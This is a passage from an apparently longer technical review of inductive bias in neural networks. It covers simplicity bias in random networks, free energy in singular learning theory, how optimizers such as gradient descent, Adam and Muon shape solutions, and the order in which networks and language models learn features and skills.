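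Real protein complexes showed a similar relation between frequency and complexity, though Johnston and colleagues attributed the close match partly to chance. Their RNA data provide a stricter test. Sequences of 30 letters can fold into about three million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them. The frequencies of these shapes in random sequences, which involve no selection, correlated at 0.71 with their frequencies in the database. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* puts the gap in frequency between the most and least common shapes at ten orders of magnitude for sequences of 20 letters and more than fifty for sequences of 100.

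The evidence for a bias towards simplicity is weaker for whole organisms. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds this bias in "biomorphs", the branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented as a toy model of development, but describes real development as much harder to test.

### Random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, with one digit for the output of each combination. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

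The researchers sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice would have been less than one in 10¹⁸. Instead, some appeared so often that the frequencies covered the whole range that a sample of this size can measure. The researchers extrapolated from these frequencies to estimate that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. They also estimated each function's complexity by compressing the string that represents it, and found that every high-probability function was simple. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the result, and a larger network that classified 1,000 photographs showed the same relation between probability and simplicity.

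This bias may explain why networks with far more weights than training examples can still generalise. Such networks can fit completely random labels, so classical statistics predicts that they should memorise their data and fail on new cases. But if most of the weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, and the real rule is also simple, a network can generalise even if nothing in the objective rewards simplicity. By the same reasoning, networks should generalise badly when the real rule is complex, and the small network did so when Valle Pérez and colleagues trained it on complex functions.

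### Training compared with random sampling

Ordinary training moves the weights step by step instead of drawing them at random, so it could reach quite different functions than random sampling would. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the two procedures would agree closely if the noise from random batches were equally strong in every direction and at every point. Even the two-weight network (w₁ + w₂)x violates this condition, because its noise never changes the difference between the weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training resembles random sampling in practice.

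In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained networks a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. Each run started from new random weights and stopped when the network classified all the training images correctly. The researchers then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images and treated each pattern of labels as a different function. All 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns are compatible with a perfect score on the training set.

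Random sampling would almost never produce a network that classifies 10,000 images correctly, so the team used a Gaussian process to estimate how often each pattern would appear among random networks that fit the data. This mathematical model describes the outputs of very wide networks with random weights. The same few tens of patterns held 90% of the probability under both random sampling and stochastic gradient descent. The two probabilities of a given pattern typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average pattern had a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. Random sampling misclassified 1.61% of the new images, and stochastic gradient descent misclassified 1.88%.

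Mingard and colleagues found similar though sometimes looser agreement with other architectures, with film reviews and pictures of clothing, and with several optimizers, each of which shifted the probabilities slightly. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts. The evidence is good for the 100 images they used, which came from the same source as the training data, but the experiment did not test whether training and random sampling would also agree on unusual inputs.

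A more direct test uses no optimizer. In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly, then tested it on new examples. These networks were about as accurate as networks trained by gradient descent, which shows that gradient descent isn't necessary for good generalisation on very small training sets. The method is impractical for larger ones. If a random network had an even chance of getting each label right, fitting 20 examples would take about a million guesses and fitting 40 about a trillion.

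### How strong the bias has to be

These experiments did not show whether the networks generalised because of their bias towards simplicity or because of some other property, since nobody had varied the bias on its own. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it by replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, and changing the spread of the starting weights. A wider spread weakens the bias in tanh networks.

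They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations of a seven-input function and tested them on the other 64. With a narrow spread, the networks generalised well when the target function was simple. With a spread eight times as wide, they did significantly worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Even with the wider spread, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this weaker bias was not enough to match the narrow-spread networks on simple targets.

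A random network can favour each simple function over each complex one and still be more likely to compute a complex function, because there are far more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−αK), with α below 1, the total probability for complexity K grows as 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.8, functions that are 100 bits more complex are together 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Training on a modest amount of data does not correct this bias towards complex functions.

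Even among the successful networks, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target when the bias was stronger and more complex when it was weaker. A network that scores perfectly in training may therefore have learned a simplified version of the rule that produced its data.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues saw the same decline in accuracy with larger networks trained on images. But they offer their account to explain why networks generalise at all, not why one good network outperforms another. They also think the success of systems such as GPT-4 probably depends on biases that the optimizer adds. The outcome of fine-tuning depends on which functions are common near the pretrained weights, and experiments on random networks do not measure this.

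### What counts as simple

The number of weights is a poor measure of simplicity. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data. Measures based on the function instead of the network tend to agree with one another, but they disagree about parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Parity is simple by Kolmogorov's measure because a very short program computes it. But changing any single input always changes the output, so a measure based on sensitivity to inputs gives parity the highest possible complexity. Measuring simplicity by how well a function's list of outputs compresses is also unreliable, because the result depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. In the usual order, the outputs of "copy the first input"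 are 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compress well, but in a shuffled order they look random and hardly compress.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures of complexity and found that a function's probability fell as its complexity rose on each of them, so their main result does not depend on the choice of measure. But the choice does matter when comparing two particular rules. Someone who claims that a network will learn rule A because it is simpler than rule B needs to state the measure and show that it is the one the network's architecture follows.

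The bias also depends on the activation function, the formula by which a unit turns its summed input into an output. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks are not inherently biased towards simple functions. In their experiments with untrained networks, the bias came from common components such as ReLUs, and other choices produced networks biased towards complex functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked which bias suits which task. They used an automatic search to design an activation function for each dataset. The search repeatedly trained networks with a candidate function and adjusted the function to improve the networks' accuracy on held-out examples.

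For image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLUs, and when it started from a ReLU it arrived at a smoothed version that engineers already use. It found clear improvements on other tasks. In one, the network was given the same images but had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten labels. ReLU networks did worse at this, and the new activation functions helped by letting networks learn more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change such as a different day of the week can abruptly change the right answer, the new functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. When more than one feature of an image predicted the label, the activation function affected which features the network relied on.

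The last result bears most directly on underdetermination, because an engineer's choice of activation function, made for speed or out of habit, can decide which of several equally predictive features a network uses. Teney and colleagues suggest that trial and error on popular image tasks led the field to ReLUs and their variants. If so, researchers selected the bias of these functions because it worked on images, and other systems built from the same components inherit it whether or not it suits their tasks.

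### Free energy and effective complexity

Counting the weight settings that compute exactly the same function works well for yes-or-no outputs, but the outputs of most networks vary continuously. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, measures instead how much room the weights have around a good solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to argue that training may prefer a simple solution even to a more accurate one. Take a solution with average loss L on n training examples. Its free energy is approximately

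F = nL + λ log n,

and its probability under random sampling is proportional to e^(−F), so the solution with the lowest free energy is the most likely. The first term measures how badly the solution fits. In the second, λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's effective complexity, and the logarithm is the natural one.

The second term comes from volume. With n examples, we can distinguish two settings of the weights only if their average losses differ by more than about 1/n, so one solution includes all the settings whose loss is within about 1/n of its minimum. As n grows, the volume of these settings shrinks in proportion to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that factor is λ log n. A solution in a broad basin, where many changes to the weights barely raise the loss, has a small λ.

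The network (w₁ + w₂)x shows why λ differs from the number of weights. Only the sum of its two weights affects the output, so with a squared-error loss the nearly perfect settings form a strip. The strip's width is proportional to the square root of the tolerated error, which gives λ = 1/2. If both weights had to take particular values, the nearly perfect settings would form a small disc with an area proportional to the tolerated error, and λ would be 1.

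A simple solution might have a loss of 0.101 and λ = 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,056 | 1,461 | simple |
| 100,000 | 10,158 | 10,576 | simple |
| 600,000 | 60,667 | 60,665 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 101,069 | 100,691 | complex |

The simple solution is the more likely result as long as 0.001n is less than 45 log n, which holds until n is about 600,000. Up to that point it is more likely even though the other solution is more accurate and always scores better on the objective.

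Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the solution developers want may be the complex one. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule of thumb that satisfies a long specification in most cases could be much simpler than a full understanding of it. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or a robot gives up some accuracy for lower complexity, which also favours simpler solutions.

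In their example, enough data eventually favours the intended solution, because its loss is slightly lower. When two solutions have exactly the same loss, the terms with L cancel, and more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for the simpler one. A difference of 1 in λ gives odds of roughly 1,000 to one in favour of the simpler solution after 1,000 examples, and a million to one after a million. Only examples on which the two solutions differ could reverse this.

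The formula describes random sampling with very large n and leaves out smaller terms, so it can't forecast what a particular training run will do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which gradient descent behaved similarly. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. The networks first approached a solution that works for new rules, then moved to one with a higher estimated λ that relied on memorising the rules in the training data. The formula predicts this order if further training acts like additional data. In this case the simpler solution also generalised better, so a low λ does not by itself show that a network has failed to learn what its training was meant to teach.

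## How the choice of optimizer changes the solution

Random sampling is most likely to find the solution that covers the largest share of possible weight settings. An optimizer follows a path from one starting point, so the solution it reaches also depends on the update rule. A model with two weights and one training example is enough to show this.

### Three perfect solutions to one equation

Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the correct output 5, so every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. Training starts with both weights at zero and lowers the squared error, (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)².

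Under gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its slope. The second input is twice the first, so w₂ always moves twice as far as w₁ and the weights keep the form (t, 2t). They fit the example when t + 4t = 5, so t = 1 and the weights are (1, 2).

Sign-based descent uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount. The two weights stay equal, at (t, t), and fit the data when 3t = 5, which gives (5/3, 5/3).

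The third case uses gradient descent again but writes each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². This is equivalent to a two-layer network in which each input passes through two equal weights in a row. The slope for each u contains u as a factor, so the weights grow like compound interest, with w₂ growing at twice the percentage rate of w₁. When w₁ has grown by a factor of k, w₂ has grown by a factor of k². If both start at 0.0001, then by the time the model fits, w₁ has grown about 158-fold to 0.016 and w₂ about 25,000-fold to 2.49. Smaller starting weights bring the result closer to (0, 2.5).

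| Training | Final weights | What this solution minimises | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | sum of squared weights | 1 |
| Sign-based descent | (5/3, 5/3) | largest weight | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on squares, tiny start | close to (0, 2.5) | sum of absolute weights | close to 0 |

All three have zero loss or can get as close to it as one likes, and the data cannot show which prediction is right.

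*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains the first row for linear models in general. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions those inputs span. Gradient descent therefore reaches the solution nearest its starting point among all those that fit the training data perfectly. If the weights start at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution, the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. The step size, random batches and momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) do not change it. With other update rules, the solution can depend on the step size when there are several training examples, so the second row's description does not hold in general.

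*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) fully analyses the model behind the third row. In this version, each weight is a difference of two squares, so it can be negative and start at exactly zero. When the squares start small, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. When they start large, it approaches the minimum-norm solution. The difference matters when only a few inputs are relevant. If r of d inputs matter, gradient descent needs roughly r log d examples to generalise well from a small start, but a number proportional to d from a large one. The model can express the same functions and fits the training data perfectly in both cases.

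### Why the boundary keeps moving

Training can reach the lowest possible squared error, but classifiers are usually trained on a loss that has no minimum. The logistic loss on a single training example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the model's score, counted as positive when the classification is correct. A larger m always means a smaller loss, so even after the model classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the weights larger.

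*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that if a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent turns it towards the maximum-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. This happens because an example with score m changes the weights by an amount roughly proportional to e^(−m). If two similar examples have scores of 1 and 2, the one closer to the boundary has about 2.7 times as much effect. As the weights grow during training, so does this ratio. Once they have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the closer example has about 22,000 times as much effect. Eventually only the nearest examples affect the boundary's direction, and it settles where it cannot move away from one of them without approaching another.

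Unlike the minimum-norm result, this one holds for any starting point. The mango network that started with all its weight on colour stopped training immediately, with the nearest mango 0.3 from its boundary. Equal weights on colour and softness would put the nearest mango about 0.5 away. With enough further training, the two weights would have evened out, and the network would have changed its classification of the fifth mango from bad to good without ever misclassifying any of the other four.

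Getting close to the maximum-margin direction can take a great deal of training. After t steps the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction is proportional only to 1/log t. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar slow improvement in a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. Its training error fell from 0.07% after 400 passes through the data to zero after 2,000, and its error on held-out images fell from 9.1% after 400 passes to 8.9% after 4,000. Between 400 and 4,000 passes, the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights made the remaining mistakes more confident. A developer who stopped when the held-out loss began to rise would have missed the improvement in accuracy.

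According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the theorem to many deep networks in 2020 and observed that margins kept growing after the training error had reached zero. The theorem is less informative for deep networks because, as Soudry and colleagues point out, many settings of a nonlinear network can share the largest margin. Something else then determines which one training reaches.

### What Adam and Muon do differently

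Developers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. Adam, long the standard choice, keeps running averages of each weight's slope (m) and squared slope (v). It changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. In the equation above, the slope for w₂ is always twice the slope for w₁, but dividing by √v cancels the difference. Adam therefore moves both weights equally and ends at (5/3, 5/3), as sign-based descent does.

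Adam also finds a different classification boundary from gradient descent. In the experiments in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024), gradient descent maximised the margin relative to the overall length of the weight vector, while Adam maximised it relative to the largest single weight. Using more inputs doesn't increase the largest weight as long as each new weight is no larger, so models trained with Adam tend to rely on their inputs more evenly.

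Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any change to a matrix is a sum of components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a certain strength. Gradient descent keeps these strengths, so strong components change the weights most. Muon sets them all to 1 by replacing the gradient UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, with UVᵀ. In an example with one training matrix that has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and exact Muon learns equal weights.

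Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow, so engineers approximate it by applying a polynomial five times, and they also add a small ε to the gradient's size before dividing by it. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with these changes Muon reaches the same maximum-margin classifier as gradient descent on linear problems. Late in training, the gradient becomes far smaller than ε, so the division no longer normalizes it and Muon's update becomes proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

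This result probably has little bearing on ordinary training runs. With Muon's usual settings and training examples of length 1, the theorem's conditions require a step size below 10⁻⁹. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) used 0.0003 to train a small transformer. The theorem may hold for larger steps, but a similar prediction about Adam failed in practice. Earlier theory that included ε predicted that Adam would reach the same classifier as gradient descent, but in the 2024 experiments Adam favored a different margin from gradient descent, with or without ε.

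### What Muon may give up for speed

Muon is popular because it trains quickly, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 models. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that this speed comes with the loss of gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions. In their analysis of simple networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and adds the others in turn, whereas a simplified Muon learns all of them at once.

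Researchers used images of handwritten digits to test how the choice of optimizer affects which features a network relies on. Each training image also contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, so a network could rely on the shape, the pixel or both. They then tested the networks on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit. The network trained by stochastic gradient descent relied more on the shape, and the one trained by Muon relied more on the pixel. Gradient descent still produced a network that relied more on the shape when training lasted 100 passes through the data instead of 10. Both networks represented both features internally, so they differed in how much they used each one.

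Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking. The pixel became the strongest pattern, so gradient descent concentrated on it, while Muon did better because it learned the shape at the same time. Muon is therefore not simply more prone to shortcuts. Whether learning patterns more evenly helps depends on whether the strongest pattern in the data is the one developers want.

In another task, a network with one shared middle layer had to translate the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input codes into outputs for seven channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input code and output channel. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and by simplified Muon both learned these 14 perfectly. The SGD network also got the other 35 right, because it had learned one common representation of the numbers. The Muon network failed on those 35 because it had memorised the training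 combinations separately.

The third task used a two-layer transformer that counted around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2, but one trained with Muon could not. This advantage disappeared with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, and also with layer normalisation or the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers contain. Adam, like Muon, failed at the original task. All the experiments were small enough to run in minutes on one processor. They show that a faster optimizer can keep a network from learning a shared rule, but they are weak evidence that Muon has this effect on large language models.

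### Noise and flat minima

Training on random batches may itself favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, over sharp ones, where they raise it steeply. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard argument to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In this argument, noise from the batches keeps the weights from settling in a sharp minimum, and a flat one should generalise better because its weights need less precision and so take fewer bits to describe. This would explain why networks trained on random batches have often generalised better than networks trained on all the data at once.

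Noise can push weights towards flatter parts of a valley in the loss. Suppose the loss is L = ½h(z)y², where y is the distance from the valley floor, z is the position along it, and h(z) is the steepness of the walls. The loss is the same everywhere on the floor, so without noise, weights on the floor stay where they are. Noise keeps moving them up the walls. The average slope along the valley is then ½h′(z)E[y²], which pushes the weights towards where the walls are less steep.

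Training on random batches adds noise to the weight updates. This noise dies out if a model can fit every training example exactly, but it persists in language modelling because even a perfect model can't be certain of the next word. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie et al., 2022) proves that the noise makes stochastic gradient descent keep drifting towards flatter solutions after reaching the lowest possible loss. The proof assumes very small steps and a smooth, connected set of best solutions. Larger batches slow the drift in proportion to their size.

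Flatness is unlikely to fully explain good generalisation, partly because raw measures of it can differ between networks that compute the same function. In a network that computes w₁w₂x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. But with a squared-error loss, the curvature at the minimum is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Similarly, multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by ten and dividing the next by ten can change the curvature without changing the function.

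A useful bias also doesn't require noise. Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution with or without random batches, and the networks that researchers found by random guessing generalised without any optimizer. However, optimizers designed to find flat minima, such as SAM, often improve generalisation, so flatness probably helps in some settings or is correlated with something else that does.

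### Equal loss, different abilities

Developers usually compare language models by their pretraining loss. Liu and colleagues tested whether this measure is enough. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text, which they generated from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They measured how well a simple classifier could predict grammatical information from each model's internal features.

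| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added objective meant to spoil later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities has the best possible loss and the least useful features. Ordinary training evidently avoids some bad solutions that would score just as well on the objective. But the spoiled model was trained with an extra objective, so the comparison doesn't show that switching between two normal optimizers would make a similar difference. Flatter models also did better on the later tasks, but this is a correlation, and some of them were also larger or had trained for longer.

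In *Nexus*, an experiment closer to real language models, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modified AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Normally an optimizer averages the gradients from several batches, all computed at the same weights. Nexus takes a small step after each batch, so each new gradient reflects the effect of the previous ones, and then passes the total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. This favours weights at which the gradients from different sources of text point in the same direction. Chen and colleagues show that this is roughly equivalent to adding a reward for such agreement to the objective, although the written objective doesn't include one.

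They trained models of three billion weights on the same data with both methods.

| Measure | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
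| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The small difference in loss does not explain the gain. A weaker setting of Nexus reached an even lower loss, 1.598, but averaged only 38.2%. Muon, by contrast, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised the average by 2.3 points, which suggests that much of its benefit came from the lower loss.

The 15-point jump in school mathematics exaggerates the underlying change. The model's loss on those problems fell by 0.032, while its loss on the mixed reasoning problems fell by 0.030 with no change in accuracy. In models of one billion weights, Nexus improved school mathematics by only two points. The benchmark losses are steadier evidence, because they all fell at both model sizes while pretraining loss barely changed.

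Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to a shorter distance between the solution and a new task's own best weights, which Nexus is designed to reduce, rather than to flatness. Near a minimum, the extra loss on the new task is about half the curvature times the square of this distance, so a flat solution far from those weights can do worse than a sharper one nearby.

### Optimizer or architecture

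The experiments on random networks suggested that most of the inductive bias is present before training, but Pascanu and colleagues argue that the field has paid too little attention to the optimizer. In one test, small networks learned three scrambled versions of the handwritten-digit task in sequence. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights affect one another, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with stochastic gradient descent or AdamW. The Shampoo networks also used fewer dimensions to represent the images, even from an identical starting point. Pascanu and colleagues describe these tests as closer to thought experiments than to proof.

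The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the random-network experiments covered only familiar kinds of input, whereas the optimizer's clearest effects appear on pixels in the wrong place, combinations left out of training, or later tasks. Architecture may explain most of why networks generalise to familiar cases at all, but the optimizer still has considerable influence on how networks handle unfamiliar ones.

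*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many such choices at equal training loss, to separate how far a network had trained from the path it took. Most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared, so the learning rate had mainly changed the speed of training. The strength of Adam-style rescaling, the batch size, the width of the network and the activation function each had a distinct effect on how training distributed its changes among the weights. For image classification, stronger rescaling lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones.

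The effects of the optimizer and the architecture depend on each other, so neither can be credited with a fixed share of the result. In Woodworth and colleagues' model, rewriting each weight as a difference of squares doesn't change which functions are available, but it changes which one gradient descent finds. In the counting task, adding standard transformer parts removed the advantage of stochastic gradient descent over Muon. Any claim that an optimizer favours simple or general solutions therefore has to specify the architecture, and a test result on one architecture may not hold for another.

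## What networks learn first and what they then ignore

Networks that perform equally well can still differ because of when they learn different features of the data. Gradient descent learns some features long before others, and each feature it learns lowers the loss, which weakens the gradient for the rest. If an early feature predicts well enough by itself, the network may never learn to use the others.

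### Why learning goes in steps

A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no activation functions between them. It can compute only linear functions, as a single layer can, so it shows what depth alone does to learning. In the smallest case, an input x passes through two weights in a row, a and b, and the correct output is sx. The network computes ux, where u = ab. With a squared-error loss, the slope for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. If the two weights start out equal, u grows at the rate

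du/dt = (2/τ) u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant. Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little of the error, s − u, is left. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives the whole curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting value. With many inputs and outputs, the data split into components, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern with its own strength s. From suitable starting weights, each component follows this equation separately. While u is small it grows like compound interest, at a rate proportional to s, so a strong component can be almost complete before a weak one has visibly begun.

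The table shows how much of two components, with strengths of 3 and 1, a network has learned if both start at 0.001.

| Time (in units of τ) | Two layers, strong component | Two layers, weak component | One layer, either component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 52% | 97% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

A single weight w that starts at zero approaches s at the rate (s − w)/τ, so a one-layer network at any moment has learned the same fraction of every component. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) draws this contrast for linear networks in general. The two designs can express the same functions and reach the same final answer here, but a developer who stopped training at time 2 would get very different networks.

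Nonlinear networks had similar learning curves on the task in the 2013 paper, which warned that this probably depends on the task.

### From linear networks to attention

When a and b are both zero, both slopes are zero, although the loss is far from its minimum. A flat point like this, from which the loss falls in some directions but not others, is called a saddle. A network that starts near a saddle leaves it slowly, so the loss plateaus. After the loss drops sharply, the network may approach a second saddle and slow down again.

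Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and simplified versions of attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of a text. They show that wherever a small network would stop learning, a larger one of the same design has matching weight settings at which it would stop too, for instance with the extra units at zero. In the larger network these settings are usually saddles. Units with identical weights stay identical because they receive identical updates, so a large network can behave for a while like a smaller one. From small starting weights, training can therefore pass from a solution that needs one unit to one that needs two, and so on. A function is "simple" in this sense if few units are enough to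 express it, which means few kinks in a ReLU network, few filters in a convolutional network and few attention heads in an attention network.

In linear networks, the steps come from differences in strength between components of the data, whereas in the simplified attention networks they come from chance differences between the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with units that grow at the rate dv/dt = v², which gives v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). A unit that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at time 49, when a unit that started at 0.01 has reached only about 0.02, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 50.

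The two causes lead to different predictions, and simulations confirmed them. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the largest starting values closer together, but widening a linear network had little effect. Giving all components the same strength removed every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in attention networks.

The account does not cover every network. Large random starting weights generally prevent the steps, and networks with tanh units probably don't follow this pattern in general. The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, although many deeper ones showed similar steps in simulations. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) found that as deep ReLU networks leave the first saddle, their deeper layers are biased towards a single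 dominant component. A proof covering all of training was still an open problem when *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) appeared.

The link to full-sized transformers is weaker still. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes it as not yet fully established. The review also cautions that a sudden improvement in performance can be the combined effect of many attention heads that each develop gradually.

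### Simple statistics before complex ones

Strength and number of units are hard to measure in a network that classifies photographs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea, the distributional simplicity bias. The idea is that networks first use simple statistics of their data, such as the average brightness of each pixel (the mean) and which pixels tend to be bright together (the covariance), and only later use relations among three or more pixels at once.

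Belrose and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them throughout training on altered images. They made the smallest edits that would give pictures in one class the mean and covariance of another. An edited aeroplane still looks roughly like an aeroplane but has the simple statistics of, say, a bird. A network that recognised shapes would call it an aeroplane, so it would choose "bird" much less often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. But at some point early in training, every network they tested chose the new class far more than 10% of the time. One type chose it for over 40% of the images about 1,000 steps into a 65,000-step run.

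The second kind of image kept a class's simple statistics and was otherwise as random as possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, these images look nothing like aeroplanes or birds to a person, but networks often classified them correctly early in training. Accuracy peaked first on images that preserved only single-pixel statistics. It peaked later, and higher, on images that also preserved the covariance between pixels. On some datasets, networks briefly did better on images with independently drawn pixels than on real photographs. As training continued, accuracy on the artificial images fell, often to below 10%.

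The edited images show that simple statistics were enough to change a network's answer, and the random images show that the network could answer without the other information in an image. Together, these results are good evidence that networks relied on simple statistics early in training.

The simple statistics of text are the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences. The same group tested how well language models learn them using Pythia, a family of models whose developers published versions from many stages of training. Belrose and colleagues used frequencies from Pythia's training data to generate artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before it. The models predicted this text well after only 64 to 256 training steps, got worse until about step 1,000, and then improved again. The later improvement probably had a different cause. By then, the largest model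 predicted tokens better towards the end of a sequence than near its start, which suggests that it was working out the statistics from the text it had just processed. A later study by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) also found that language models learn the frequencies of shorter sequences before those of longer ones.

These networks went on to learn more complex patterns after they had learned simple statistics. Simple statistics predict real photographs and real text imperfectly, so learning the more complex patterns could still reduce the networks' errors.

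### The order in which language models acquire skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked whether whole skills also appear in a fixed order. They call this idea the implicit curriculum hypothesis, because nobody arranges the training text as lessons. They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 points during the first trillion tokens of training. Of the 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a word, capitalizing it or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

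They counted a skill as acquired when a model first exceeded 80% accuracy, then compared the order of acquisition between every pair of models. The average rank correlation over the 45 pairs was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, and individual pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying early, followed by changes between capitals and lower case, then grammatical changes such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The correlation was still 0.87 between Amber, a model trained mostly on ordinary language, and Crystal, a model trained on a mixture with much more code.

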